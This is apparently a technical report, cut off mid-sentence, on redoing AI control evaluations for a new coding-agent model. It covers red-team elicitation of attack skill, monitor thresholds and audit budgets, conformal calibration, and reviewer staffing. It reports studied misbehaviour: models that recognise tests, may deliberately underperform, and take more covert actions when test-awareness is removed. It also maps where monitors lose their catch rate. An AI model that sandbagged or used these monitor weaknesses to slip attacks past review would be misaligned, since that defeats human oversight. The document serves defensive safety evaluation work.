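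Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro sets alert thresholds for dangerous capabilities, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). If a model stays below the alert threshold for a capability, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test will stay below the critical level for that capability.

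According to the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model lacks the stealth and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) to cause severe harm while hiding its aims. Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed the safety case, object that DeepMind is actively working to increase some of these abilities. Situational awareness and some of the skills that underlie stealth also make a product more useful. They want the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid, and they recommend that reviewers ask developers to justify how long a case remains valid. DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft of the review, but the review's main text reports no reply to this objection.

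DeepMind's assumption could still be reasonable if the alert threshold is far enough below the critical level. If an ability doubles every four months and the company tests every six months, a model just below the alert threshold could have a successor about 2.8 times as able before the next test. The alert threshold would therefore have to be at most about 35% of the critical level. Faster progress would require a wider gap or more frequent tests.

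### How small a change is small enough

None of these rules sets a numerical threshold for a small change. The Code disregards "minor" increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk, and OpenAI looks for "material" changes. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access may be enough for outside testers of a minor update and that significant jumps in capability call for deeper access, but they do not define "minor" either. Version numbers are a poor guide to the size of a change. OpenAI's own figures for the step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, cited by Iacono, include gains of 5.8 to 15.1 percentage points on four benchmarks.

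For a control evaluation, the company could start by working out how far the catch rate can fall before the safety case fails. Suppose the coding agent's safety case requires a catch rate of at least 65%, and the old model's evaluation measured 72%. If nothing else changed, the case would still hold if the monitor flagged 73% of attacks instead of 80%, or if reviewers recognised 82% of the attacks they read instead of 90%. The false positive rate can rise only slightly, because the old model's flags already use the whole audit budget. If it rose from 0.5% to 0.55%, reviewers could read only 91% of the flags, which would lower the catch rate to about 65%.

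Small changes can also add up. Four updates that each lowered the catch rate by two points would take it from 72% to 64%, though none would look serious alone. The company should therefore compare each new model with the last one that went through a full evaluation, even if it has released others since. Similarly, under the EU Code, a reference model must normally have completed the full assessment itself.

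To make the comparison, the company could run a short test like the "sentinel bridge" Iacono proposes, in which researchers rerun a small, justified subset of cases on the new model. They choose the cases most likely to change the conclusion, such as difficult items, important failures and results close to a threshold. Rerunning the old model on the same cases would take more work, but it would separate the effect of the new model from the effects of any changes to the monitor or the test software since the last evaluation.

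The part of the test that uses harmless work is fairly easy to rerun. The new model could repeat one day's 100,000 tasks in an isolated copy of the company's systems, with the old model's logs as the comparison. If the monitor flagged 500 of these tasks, the 95% confidence interval would be about 456 to 544 flags. The top of that range is just below 550, the number at which the safety case would be close to failing.

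The comparison is harder for attacks because the company has far fewer of them. Replaying the old attacks would reveal little about the new model's skill, so suppose the red team prepares 50 attacks with each model and the monitor flags 40 in both cases. The measured flagging rates are identical, but the true rates could differ by as much as 16 percentage points in either direction. To narrow that to seven points, the red team would need about 250 attacks with each model. But a small test can reveal a large deterioration. If the monitor flagged only 25 of the new model's 50 attacks, the company would know that the old figure no longer held and could go straight to a full retest.

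The team should also compare the results task by task. Reynolds cites 32 comparisons in which researchers added irrelevant material to benchmark questions. The average score moved by a median of 0.7 percentage points, while scores on individual questions moved by a median of almost seven. Similarly, the monitor could flag 80% of each model's attacks but miss different ones. If the newly missed attacks were all attempts to steal data, the new model would be more dangerous even though the flagging rate was the same.

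Before the bridging test, the company should decide what result would let it keep the old evidence and what it will do if the result is unclear. In Reynolds's legal example, the firm accepts a defect rate below 3%. One defect in 200 reviewed memos meets that standard, but two leave the question unresolved because the true rate could be as high as 3.11%. An unclear bridging test should likewise lead to more testing. Iacono leaves open whether small bridging tests predict the results of full reruns, so a company that wants to rely on them should first run both for a few models and see how often they agree.

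## Measuring how well the new model can attack

The red team measures the new model's attack skill through repeated rounds of elicitation. The team starts with a checkpoint of the new model, a set of attack tasks, the tools the model may use and a budget. The tasks run in isolated copies of the company's systems, so a successful attack harms nobody. The budget usually limits tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which caps how much work the model can put into one attempt.

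The red team runs the tasks, reads the transcripts to find out why attempts failed, improves the set-up and runs the tasks again. Some attempts fail because of faults in the test, such as a tool that crashes or an instruction that the model misreads. Each round should remove some of these faults, until most of the remaining failures are due to the model's lack of skill. The result is a success rate at a stated level of effort, for example 32% after five rounds with 10 million tokens per attempt.

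Measuring how well the new model can attack is the least predictable part of the schedule, because nobody knows at the start how many rounds it will take. A round can end with no improvement, or a small fix can double the success rate. The team may also have to write new tasks if the existing ones prove too easy. This kind of work led Apollo to decline a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

### How long a round takes

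A rough formula for the total is

*total time = number of rounds × (run time + analysis time)*

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the most detailed published description of such work. It covers capability tests with no monitor or reviewers, but the steps are similar. METR's staff first connect the new model to their test software and study how it behaves. They then do the elicitation on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work step by step. Afterwards they run the model on a larger test set, with six independent runs per task and about 1,000 runs in all. Because the two sets are separate, the team can't tune the set-up to the tasks that produce the final score.

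In theory the 1,000 runs take about a day, but the whole process typically takes METR at least one to two weeks. The infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and several people review the runs in which the model may have cheated. Even if every run worked the first time, more computing capacity could save only a small part of those weeks.

Suppose the coding agent's red team has 40 attack tasks and makes five attempts at each, so each round has 200 runs. If the runs take one day and analysis and repairs take another two, five rounds take 15 days and ten rounds take 30. The team can estimate the length of a round from its last evaluation, but it has much less information for estimating how many rounds it will need.

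### Longer tasks make slower and costlier rounds

With enough computing capacity, the red team could make all 200 attempts at once, but the round would still last as long as its slowest attempt. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. If an attack would take a skilled person 40 hours and the model works four times as fast, the round would take at least 10 hours.

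This minimum rises as models improve, because the team needs harder tasks to measure a more skilful model. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon in this update doubles roughly every 3.6 months and that recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week.

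At that rate, task length quadruples in a little over seven months. If the model's speed relative to people stayed the same, the 10-hour minimum would become 40 hours. With two days of analysis per round, five rounds would then take 18 days instead of 12.

The doubling time is a firmer basis for planning than the time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. The time horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

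Time horizons on well-specified tasks may also overstate what a model could do inside a real company. Faisal cites the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to calculate time horizons on real work at an 80% success rate. Naam got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. A red team should therefore test attacks in copies of the company's own systems rather than infer attack skill from a general benchmark.

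Cost also rises with task length. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, used METR's earlier data to compare the cost of runs with the time each task takes a human. Doubling the human time typically doubled the cost. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* found a similar pattern for tokens, using the cheapest successful run for each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. AISI fitted a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task twice as long would need 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. However, AISI's own examples rise faster, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. It is reasonable to plan for cost to double when task length doubles, but this could be an underestimate.

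*Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites measurements by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, in which Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. At those rates, 1,000 runs would cost about $26,500 and take 7.5 hours with 100 runs at a time. If task lengths followed METR's trend for a year and token prices stayed the same, the same number of runs would cost about ten times as much.

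A team that can't afford to run every task might drop the longest ones. Bova simulated this choice for evaluators who want to detect when models can do about two weeks of human work. When the evaluators used a weighted average score, a tight budget delayed detection and made them more likely to miss the change entirely. The delay disappeared when they fitted a curve of success against task length, as METR does. But Bova's simulated models followed exactly this kind of curve, which favoured the method. A real model's success on long attacks might not follow the trend from short ones.

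### Why the old budget understates the new model

Keeping the last evaluation's token budget could hide much of the new model's progress, although it would make the schedule easier to predict and the comparison with the old model seem fair. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of leading models on its cybersecurity tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, measured at an 80% success rate with 2.5 million tokens per task. When it later raised the budget to 50 million tokens, the estimated time horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

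The larger budget also made progress look faster. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do*, the time horizon for models from the past year doubled every 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens, compared with 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million. The gap between the time horizons measured at the two budgets therefore grows with each generation, and a company that kept its budget fixed would underestimate each new model by more than the last.

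These findings come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which covers more than cybersecurity. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with five attempts per task under each of two conditions. Models were told whether their answers were correct in only one of the conditions. The models could submit further answers, and could also summarise their earlier work when they ran out of context. Existing data from two cybersecurity benchmarks brought the total to 12 models.

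The table gives the average gain from a typical published budget to the study's larger one.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks by text command | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
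| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. When AISI instead compared budgets of 1 million and 10 million tokens, performance on these benchmarks rose by about 25%.

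McFadyen and colleagues also examined what had improved between model generations. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, solved those tasks more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens on only four. Reach and consistency both matter to a red team, because an attack newly within reach is a new threat and consistency affects a model's chance of success if it gets only one try.

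None of these benchmarks had a monitor, so the gains might be smaller in a control evaluation. AISI found that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running its code. A model attacking a protocol usually can't check how suspicious its actions look, and a longer attempt gives the monitor more to read.

### Reading the curve of success against effort

The team can test several token budgets with one set of runs by giving every attempt a large budget and recording how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. It can then plot the share of attempts that would have succeeded within each smaller budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the measured success rate is a lower bound.

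McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of the curve by comparing the full budget with half of it:

*slope = (success at full budget − success at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2*

The slope is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat a slope below one point as weak growth. Suppose 26% of the coding agent's 200 attack attempts succeed within 5 million tokens and 32% within 10 million. The slope is then about 20 points, so a larger budget would very probably raise the success rate.

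Suppose instead that none of the 200 attempts first succeeds between 5 and 10 million tokens. The measured curve is flat over that range, but 200 attempts are too few to show that it has reached its limit, because the true share of such late successes could still be as high as 1.5%, a slope of five points. A single late success would have produced a slope of 1.7 points and failed the test for weak growth.

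A curve can also flatten because of the test set-up. The software may stop the model after a fixed number of steps or lose track of earlier work on a long task. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, but letting them revise their answers had raised the share of high-scoring attempts by 14 percentage points. A tester who accepted only first answers might have seen the curve flatten at a lower level and mistaken that level for the models' limit.

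On hard tasks, a model's completion rate can stay at zero until the token budget is large. One of AISI's cybersecurity exercises, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, completion rates would not have distinguished models that could finish the exercise on a larger budget from models that could not.

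### When to stop

More tokens are only one kind of effort. The other is the red team's own work on tools and instructions, and *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* warns that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much further engineering would add. The team can get some idea by recording the success rate after every round, as in this illustration:

| Round | What the team changed | Success rate |
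|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (set-up from the last evaluation) | 12% |
| 2 | Repaired a tool that kept crashing | 21% |
| 3 | Raised the token budget | 31% |
| 4 | Rewrote the instructions | 32% |
| 5 | Added worked examples | 32% |
| 6 | Improved the model's notes on long tasks | 44% |

A team that stopped after round 5 would have reported 32%, and the two flat rounds would have seemed to confirm that figure. Reading the transcripts might have prevented this mistake. If the model repeats work it has already done in many of the failed attempts, the set-up still has a fault, even though the last two changes made no difference.

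The red team should choose a stopping rule before the first round, when it does not yet know which result would be convenient. It could stop once the token curve is flat, two very different changes have brought no clear gain, and a sample of failed attempts shows few faults in the test. Two rounds of 200 runs can differ by about nine percentage points by chance, so the final measurement needs more runs than the tuning rounds. It needs still more if successes are very rare, which is why the early-stopping tool in AISI's *Optimal stopping* requires extra data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

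If the deadline comes first, the team should report the success rate as a lower bound, and the safety case should leave a margin because further rounds might have raised it. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether giving a model more tokens still lets it complete new tasks. That would help teams set the token budget but not the number of rounds.

If the attacks in round 2 succeed too often for the safety case to hold, the red team can stop, because further elicitation could only make the result worse. The company can then start strengthening its safeguards. A result that supports the safety case can take much longer, because the team has to show that it has looked hard enough for stronger attacks.

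### Checking whether the model is really trying

Even a careful series of rounds will understate attack skill if the model deliberately underperforms. The red team therefore has to check for deliberate underperformance and, separately, for evaluation awareness, since a model can recognise a test and still perform at its full ability. A model openly instructed to attack will often recognise that it is being tested, and whether this changes its performance matters more than the recognition itself.

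The simplest way to check whether a model is aware of being tested is to read its written reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark as models that wrote that they might be in a test. But a model can recognise a test without writing it down. Anthropic found written signs of awareness in Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 0.8%, and unwritten signs at a rate of 6.5% when it examined the model's internal activity.

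Among other tools, Anthropic used a probe for this, which is a simple classifier that detects a particular idea in a model's internal activity. Researchers built it from pairs of prompts in which one suggests a test and the other doesn't. Another Anthropic method, which translates internal activity into ordinary language, found signs of awareness 16% of the time in cases where the model had written nothing about it. These figures show that reading the written reasoning can miss most of a model's awareness, but they don't show that awareness is rising, because the methods differ.

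Evaluators can test whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by changing what the model appears to believe. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed thoughts about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The editing itself is unlikely to explain the effect, because removing and inserting the thoughts moved the rate in opposite directions. The experiment measured how often o3 misbehaved, so a red team would have to repeat the comparison using attack success instead.

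Evaluators with access to the model's internal activity can also suppress its representation of being in a test while it works. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Such interventions can also impair a model's general skill, so if attack success falls, the team can't conclude that the model had been trying its best before.

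Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect, because a model that holds back can look the same as one that lacks the skill. Evaluators can check for it by briefly training the model on examples of success at similar tasks. If its success rate then jumps, it probably had most of the skill already. They can also test a version with less safety training, which is less likely to refuse or make a half-hearted attempt.

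If the new model does worse than its predecessor on a few attack tasks, that is only weak evidence that it is holding back. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set. The drop is still a reason to read the transcripts of those tasks.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the model's raw reasoning, the ability to train it further, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to its internal activity. Apollo carries out such evaluations itself, so it has an interest in wider access, but its measurements support the case for it. A company that repeats its own evaluation already has this access and can start the checks without negotiating.

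Apollo Research doesn't say how long these checks take, so a company can only estimate the time from the number of extra runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a change as large as the one from 13.2% to 24.2%, a team needs about 190 runs with the intervention and 190 without. The coding agent's red team already has 200 ordinary runs from its last round, so it would need only the runs with the intervention, which would take about one more day. Preparation could take longer, because a probe built for one model's internal activity will not generally work on the next model.

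If the check shows that the model has been holding back, the delay is much longer. The red team tuned its tools and instructions while the model was holding back, so they may work poorly once it stops. The team would have to repeat the rounds, which at three days each could add another 15 days.

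## Resetting the suspicion threshold and the audit budget

Once the red team has prepared new attacks, the company can reset the suspicion threshold. In the running example, reviewers can check 500 of the coding agent's 100,000 daily tasks. Almost all the tasks are harmless, so the threshold has to be the score that only 0.5% of harmless tasks exceed. The company has to choose the threshold and the audit budget together, because a lower threshold flags more tasks and so requires more reviewers.

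The company could have reviewers read the 500 highest-scoring tasks each day instead of using a fixed threshold. The result would be almost the same, since the 500th score would act as that day's threshold. But the ranking is complete only at the end of the day, which is too late to stop an attack in progress.

### How a new model moves the scores

A new model's harmless work can get higher suspicion scores because it is longer, less familiar, or even better done. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a fixed classifier that compares an AI agent's email replies with the records the agent has retrieved. At the standard threshold, the classifier flagged 70 of 192 harmless replies from GPT-6 Luna and 98 of 192 from GPT-6.1 Sol.

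Half of the requests in that test asked the agent to quote a record or reuse a template. Sol copied the whole text in 93 of these 96 cases and Luna in 30, and the classifier flagged every complete copy. All of Sol's extra flags came from these requests, so the classifier flagged Sol more often largely because Sol followed its instructions more fully. A monitor that takes the task into account would probably make fewer such mistakes.

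Normal curves give a rough idea of what a shift costs. Suppose the old model's harmless tasks have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The threshold that 0.5% of them exceed is then 2.58. Suppose also that attacks have the same spread around an average of 3. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z, then

*share of harmless tasks flagged = 1 − Φ(2.58) = 0.5%*

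*share of attacks flagged = 1 − Φ(2.58 − 3) = 66%*

If the new model's harmless scores are 0.3 higher on average, the old threshold flags about 1.1% of them (1 − Φ(2.28)), more than twice what the reviewers can check. Raising the threshold by 0.3, to 2.88, brings the flags back to 500 a day, but the monitor then flags only 55% of attacks. If reviewers recognise 90% of the attacks they read, the catch rate falls from 60% to 49%.

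The table shows this case beside three others. The attacks are the same in every row.

| New model's harmless scores | Flags a day at the old threshold | Attacks flagged after the reset to 500 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 500 | 66% |
| 0.3 higher on average | About 1,140 | 55% |
| 0.3 lower on average | About 200 | 77% |
| Same average, spread 10% wider | About 960 | 57% |

The company might overlook a fall in the scores, because the only visible effect is that reviewers have less to do. If the company kept the old threshold, the monitor would still flag 66% of attacks, while lowering it would raise that to 77% with the same staff. Comparing averages alone is not enough, because a slightly wider spread (last row) does almost as much damage as the higher average.

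In the running example, the monitor flagged 80% of the old model's attacks, which corresponds to an average attack score of about 3.4. If the harmless scores rose by 0.3, resetting the threshold would lower the flagged share to 71% and the catch rate from 72% to 64%. The illustrative safety case requires a catch rate of 65%, so it would fail even though the new model attacked no better than the old one.

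If attack scores also rose by 0.3, resetting the threshold would not reduce the share of attacks caught, because the gap between attacks and harmless work would be unchanged. The company therefore has to score the red team's new attacks along with the harmless work. It should also set the threshold from the actual scores instead of a normal curve fitted to them, since the threshold depends on the most extreme 0.5% of tasks, where a fitted curve is least reliable.

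### How many harmless tasks the team needs

A flag rate of 0.5% is hard to measure precisely because flags are rare. For a true rate *p* and *n* independent tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

*standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

If the monitor flags 0.5% of harmless tasks, the standard error of the measured rate is about 0.22 percentage points with 1,000 tasks and 0.07 with 10,000. A sample of 1,000 should contain five flags on average but could contain one or ten. Scaled up to a day of 100,000 tasks, those results would suggest 100 or 1,000 flags.

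The team can allow for this error by aiming for a flag rate below 0.5%. For the example in which harmless scores have risen by 0.3, the next table gives the rate the team would have to aim for to be 95% sure that the true rate stays within the audit budget.

| Harmless tasks scored | Standard error (points) | Flag rate to aim for | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.20% | 43% |
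| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.39% | 52% |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.46% | 54% |

If the team knew the scores exactly, it could aim for 0.5% and flag 55% of attacks. With a sample of 1,000 tasks, the share flagged is 12 percentage points lower. Increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 tasks raises it by only two points. Ten thousand tasks is a reasonable minimum for this agent, and more are worth running if that is cheap.

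These figures assume that the tasks are independent, but tasks from the same project tend to be similar. If they came in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 10,000 tasks would provide about as much information as 3,400 independent ones. Xiao allowed for such grouping by resampling whole request templates, and got a 95% interval of 22% to 52% for Luna's flag rate. Treating the replies as independent would have given about 30% to 43%. The interval was wider partly because the resampling also let the mix of tasks vary, as it can in a real company.

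### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way of choosing the threshold that comes with a guarantee about false positives. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied it to language models that screen email for phishing and spam. The team first fixes every detail of the monitor and then scores *n* tasks that it has confirmed to be harmless. For each new task *x*, it calculates

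*p(x) = (1 + number of the n harmless tasks that scored at least as high as x) ÷ (n + 1)*

The monitor flags the task if *p(x)* is no higher than the target rate. With 10,000 harmless tasks and a target of 0.5%, it flags a new task if no more than 49 of them scored as high or higher.

The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new task is harmless and comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 10,001 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top 50 is 50 in 10,001, just under 0.5%. This holds for a score distribution of any shape, and tied scores only make the method more cautious. The method needs at least 199 harmless tasks, because with fewer, *p(x)* can never be as low as 0.5% and the monitor would flag nothing.

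The 0.5% is an average over all the samples the team might have drawn, so one unlucky sample can still produce too many flags. When Bista and colleagues aimed for 1%, the false positive rate averaged 0.6% at every sample size they tried. Its standard deviation fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 examples to 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend using at least 1,000 examples, and having humans review everything while a new system has too little data. A 0.5% target requires more examples, because the same error is larger relative to the target.

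Conformal calibration also doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate for attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4 screening email and a target false positive rate of 1%, it cut the false positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the share of malicious or unwanted email detected fell from 94% to 88%. A company has to check separately whether the detection rate at its chosen threshold is acceptable.

Another problem was that Claude gave only 11 different scores. Near the coding agent's target of 0.5%, the available false positive rates would be 0.2%, with 73% of bad email detected, and 0.8%, with 88% detected. For 100,000 tasks a day, those rates give 200 or 800 flags, and no threshold gives 500. Averaging several scores for each item creates finer steps. With GPT-4o, averaging three runs instead of using one raised the number of different scores from 33 to 105 and detection from 29% to 73%, while the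 false positive rate stayed at about 0.5%. The monitor then costs three times as much to run.

### Why the old calibration stops working

The guarantee requires the calibration tasks and the new tasks to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probability of any pattern of scores. Harmless tasks done by the old model and by its successor do not generally meet this condition, so the team can keep the method but needs a new calibration sample.

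If two sets of harmless work differ by a total variation distance of ε, the false positive rate is at most the target plus ε. This distance is the largest possible difference in the probability the two sets assign to any event. For two normal curves 0.3 standard deviations apart, ε is about 12%, so the bound is 12.5%, although the actual rate in the example is 1.1%. The bound is too far above the likely rate for a company to use it to plan staffing.

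Smaller changes than a new model can break the guarantee. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the trained models and questions the same and changed only the numerical precision and the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's choices are. They calibrated sets of answers to contain the right one 90% of the time. In one comparison across eight small models, the sets met that target when the settings matched those used for calibration, but coverage averaged 64% when the settings differed and fell to 51% in the worst case. Coverage barely dropped for other combinations of model, test and settings. A company should therefore record how it runs both the agent and the monitor, and check the flag rate whenever an engineer changes either setup.

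Changes of prompt or subject have had similar effects. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports on a system that answers only when it is confident enough to keep its risk of error below 10%. When a new prompt told the model to reason first, the old threshold gave a risk of 20.3%. Recalibration cut this to 6.7%, but the system then answered only 36% of questions instead of 67%. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026), a threshold calibrated on arithmetic with a 5% target gave an error rate of 14.8% on a set of math word problems. A threshold calibrated on the word problems happened to come close to the target on arithmetic, so the team can't assume that a mismatch will always show up as extra errors.

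A threshold set using the right model can still be wrong if the calibration requests are unrepresentative. Xiao also set a separate threshold for each model, at a level that flagged none of that model's 192 calibration replies. On new request templates, those thresholds flagged 15 of Luna's 192 replies (8%) and 69 of Sol's (36%). If the calibration requests had been representative, zero flags in 192 would have suggested a true rate below about 1.6%.

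### Getting ordinary work before ordinary use

So the team needs thousands of examples of the new model's ordinary work before the model has done any. The quickest way to get them is to replay a day's old tasks, as described earlier, which produces 100,000 scores. But staff chose those tasks for the old model and will probably give a more capable model longer and harder ones. A replay also can't fully reproduce the way people answer an agent's questions and change their instructions halfway through a task.

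OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that reads the whole course of a session and can pause it. It then restored limited access. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists both simulated deployment and monitoring of real internal use among the company's methods.

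A restricted trial supplies real work while the risk is still limited. The company could give the new coding agent 500 tasks a day with narrow permissions, and its reviewers could then read every one. The monitor would need no threshold at first, because nothing would go unread. As the company increased the number of tasks, the same 500 reviews would cover a smaller share of them and the threshold would have to rise. With the shifted scores from the earlier example, the monitor would flag these shares of attacks:

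| Tasks a day | Share reviewers can check | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 92% |
| 20,000 | 2.5% | 77% |
| 50,000 | 1% | 65% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 55% |

In a week at 500 tasks a day, the agent would complete 3,500 tasks. The threshold set from the replay should flag about 18 of them if the true rate is the intended 0.5%, and about 40 if it is 1.1%. At the lower rate, chance would rarely produce more than 26 flags, so a week is long enough to notice a doubling. Collecting 10,000 tasks at that pace would take 20 days. If the first week went well, the company could move to 5,000 tasks a day and have another 10,000 within two days. Reviewers would then read only the highest-scoring tenth instead of every task, but those are the only tasks that affect where a 0.5% threshold falls.

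That reading is essential because the calibration sample should contain only harmless work. If reviewers mistook an attack for harmless work, it would push the threshold up and make similar attacks harder to catch. Bista and colleagues list this contamination among the direct threats to the guarantee. They also point out that confirmed-harmless examples are rarely a random sample. The first users in a trial may be enthusiasts who choose suitable tasks. The company should therefore reset the threshold after each expansion.

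The trial uses the model, so a hostile model could attack during it. Full review and narrow permissions reduce that danger but don't remove it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* has the same order of steps: contained research, closely monitored internal deployment, then external deployment.

### How many people the reviews require

Six minutes per review, as in the earlier example, might be enough for short code changes, but long agent tasks take more reading. At 20 minutes each, 500 reviews take about 167 hours, which would occupy 21 people for a full eight-hour day.

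If the new model's work takes twice as long to read, the company needs 42 reviewers, or its current 21 can check only 250 tasks a day. With half as many reviews, the company can still catch more than half as many attacks if it raises the threshold to match. In the example with shifted scores, the share of attacks flagged would fall from 55% to 46%. If the company kept the old threshold and reviewers read a random half of the flagged tasks, they would see only about 27% of attacks.

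More staff could also make up for the shift in scores. To keep the old threshold and flag 66% of attacks, the company would have to review about 1,140 tasks a day. At 20 minutes each, that takes 48 people, so recovering the 11 percentage points lost in the reset would take 27 extra reviewers. Hiring and training that many people who can judge unfamiliar code could easily take longer than the rest of the rerun.

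Reviewing each flag promptly would require more staff. If the agent works day and night, seven people would have to be reading at every hour, which fills 21 shifts a day and needs about 30 employees working five days a week. Even that would leave no slack if flags averaged 500 a day, because about half of all days would exceed 500. Flags would also probably arrive in bursts when many tasks of one kind ran together. A threshold that gives about 460 flags a day on average would leave some room, although a burst could still create a backlog.

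A company can reduce the load by finding out which harmless tasks cause the flags. In Xiao's test, the classifier flagged none of the ordinary acknowledgements from either model and only two of each model's 48 paraphrases. Nearly all the false positives came from authorised copying. If copying had made up a tenth of Sol's tasks instead of half, the flag rate would have been about 12% instead of 51%. If a few kinds of harmless work also fill the coding agent's queue, the company could improve the monitor for that work or set a separate threshold for it. After either change, it would need new attacks of the same kind to check that the monitor still flagged them.

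### Measuring the reviewers again

To update the reviewers' 90% recognition rate, the company can mix the red team's new attacks into the queue of ordinary flags without telling reviewers which tasks are tests. If reviewers recognise 45 of 50 attacks, the estimate is again 90%, but the 95% interval runs from 79% to 96%. If they recognise 180 of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%.

It is hard to make such a test both fast and realistic. Reading 200 attacks takes about 67 hours of reviewer time, and the reviewers together could finish in less than a day if they did nothing else. But they would then know that attacks were common and would probably look harder than usual. If the company hid ten attacks among each day's 500 reviews, the conditions would be closer to normal, but the test would take 20 days. A reasonable compromise is to collect 50 results in the first five days, while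 the restricted trial is running, and continue the test after the agent's work expands.

The company should also record how often reviewers raise an alarm over harmless work, because every false alarm interrupts somebody and may stop a useful task.

Reading random tasks that the monitor has not flagged is a poor substitute for planting attacks. If reviewers read 25 of these tasks a day for 30 days and find nothing, the true share of attacks among unflagged tasks could still be as high as 0.4%, or about 400 a day. Random reading is better at revealing kinds of suspicious work that nobody thought to test. OpenAI does both, according to its October 2026 post *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, which covers tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks as well as audits of current internal traffic.

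### Letting AI systems do some of the reviewing

An AI reviewer can read the monitor's flags first and pass on only the ones that still look suspicious. The company can check this reviewer in the same two ways as a person, by verifying its verdicts by hand and planting known cases. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) used both checks on a detector that looks for AI agents reaching an answer without doing the work. Checking by hand confirmed all 63 positive verdicts on two of the models. The researchers then inserted the correct answer into runs that the detector had cleared. The detector flagged 36 of 38 runs in which nothing the agent had done accounted for the answer, and wrongly flagged 2 of 45 in which the agent's own code had produced it.

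If an AI reviewer did equally well on the coding agent's flags, the company could lower the threshold until the monitor flagged 5% of harmless tasks, or 5,000 a day. With the shifted scores, the monitor would then flag 85% of attacks. The AI reviewer would pass on 95% of those, together with about 220 harmless tasks, and people would recognise 90% of the attacks that reached them. The catch rate would be

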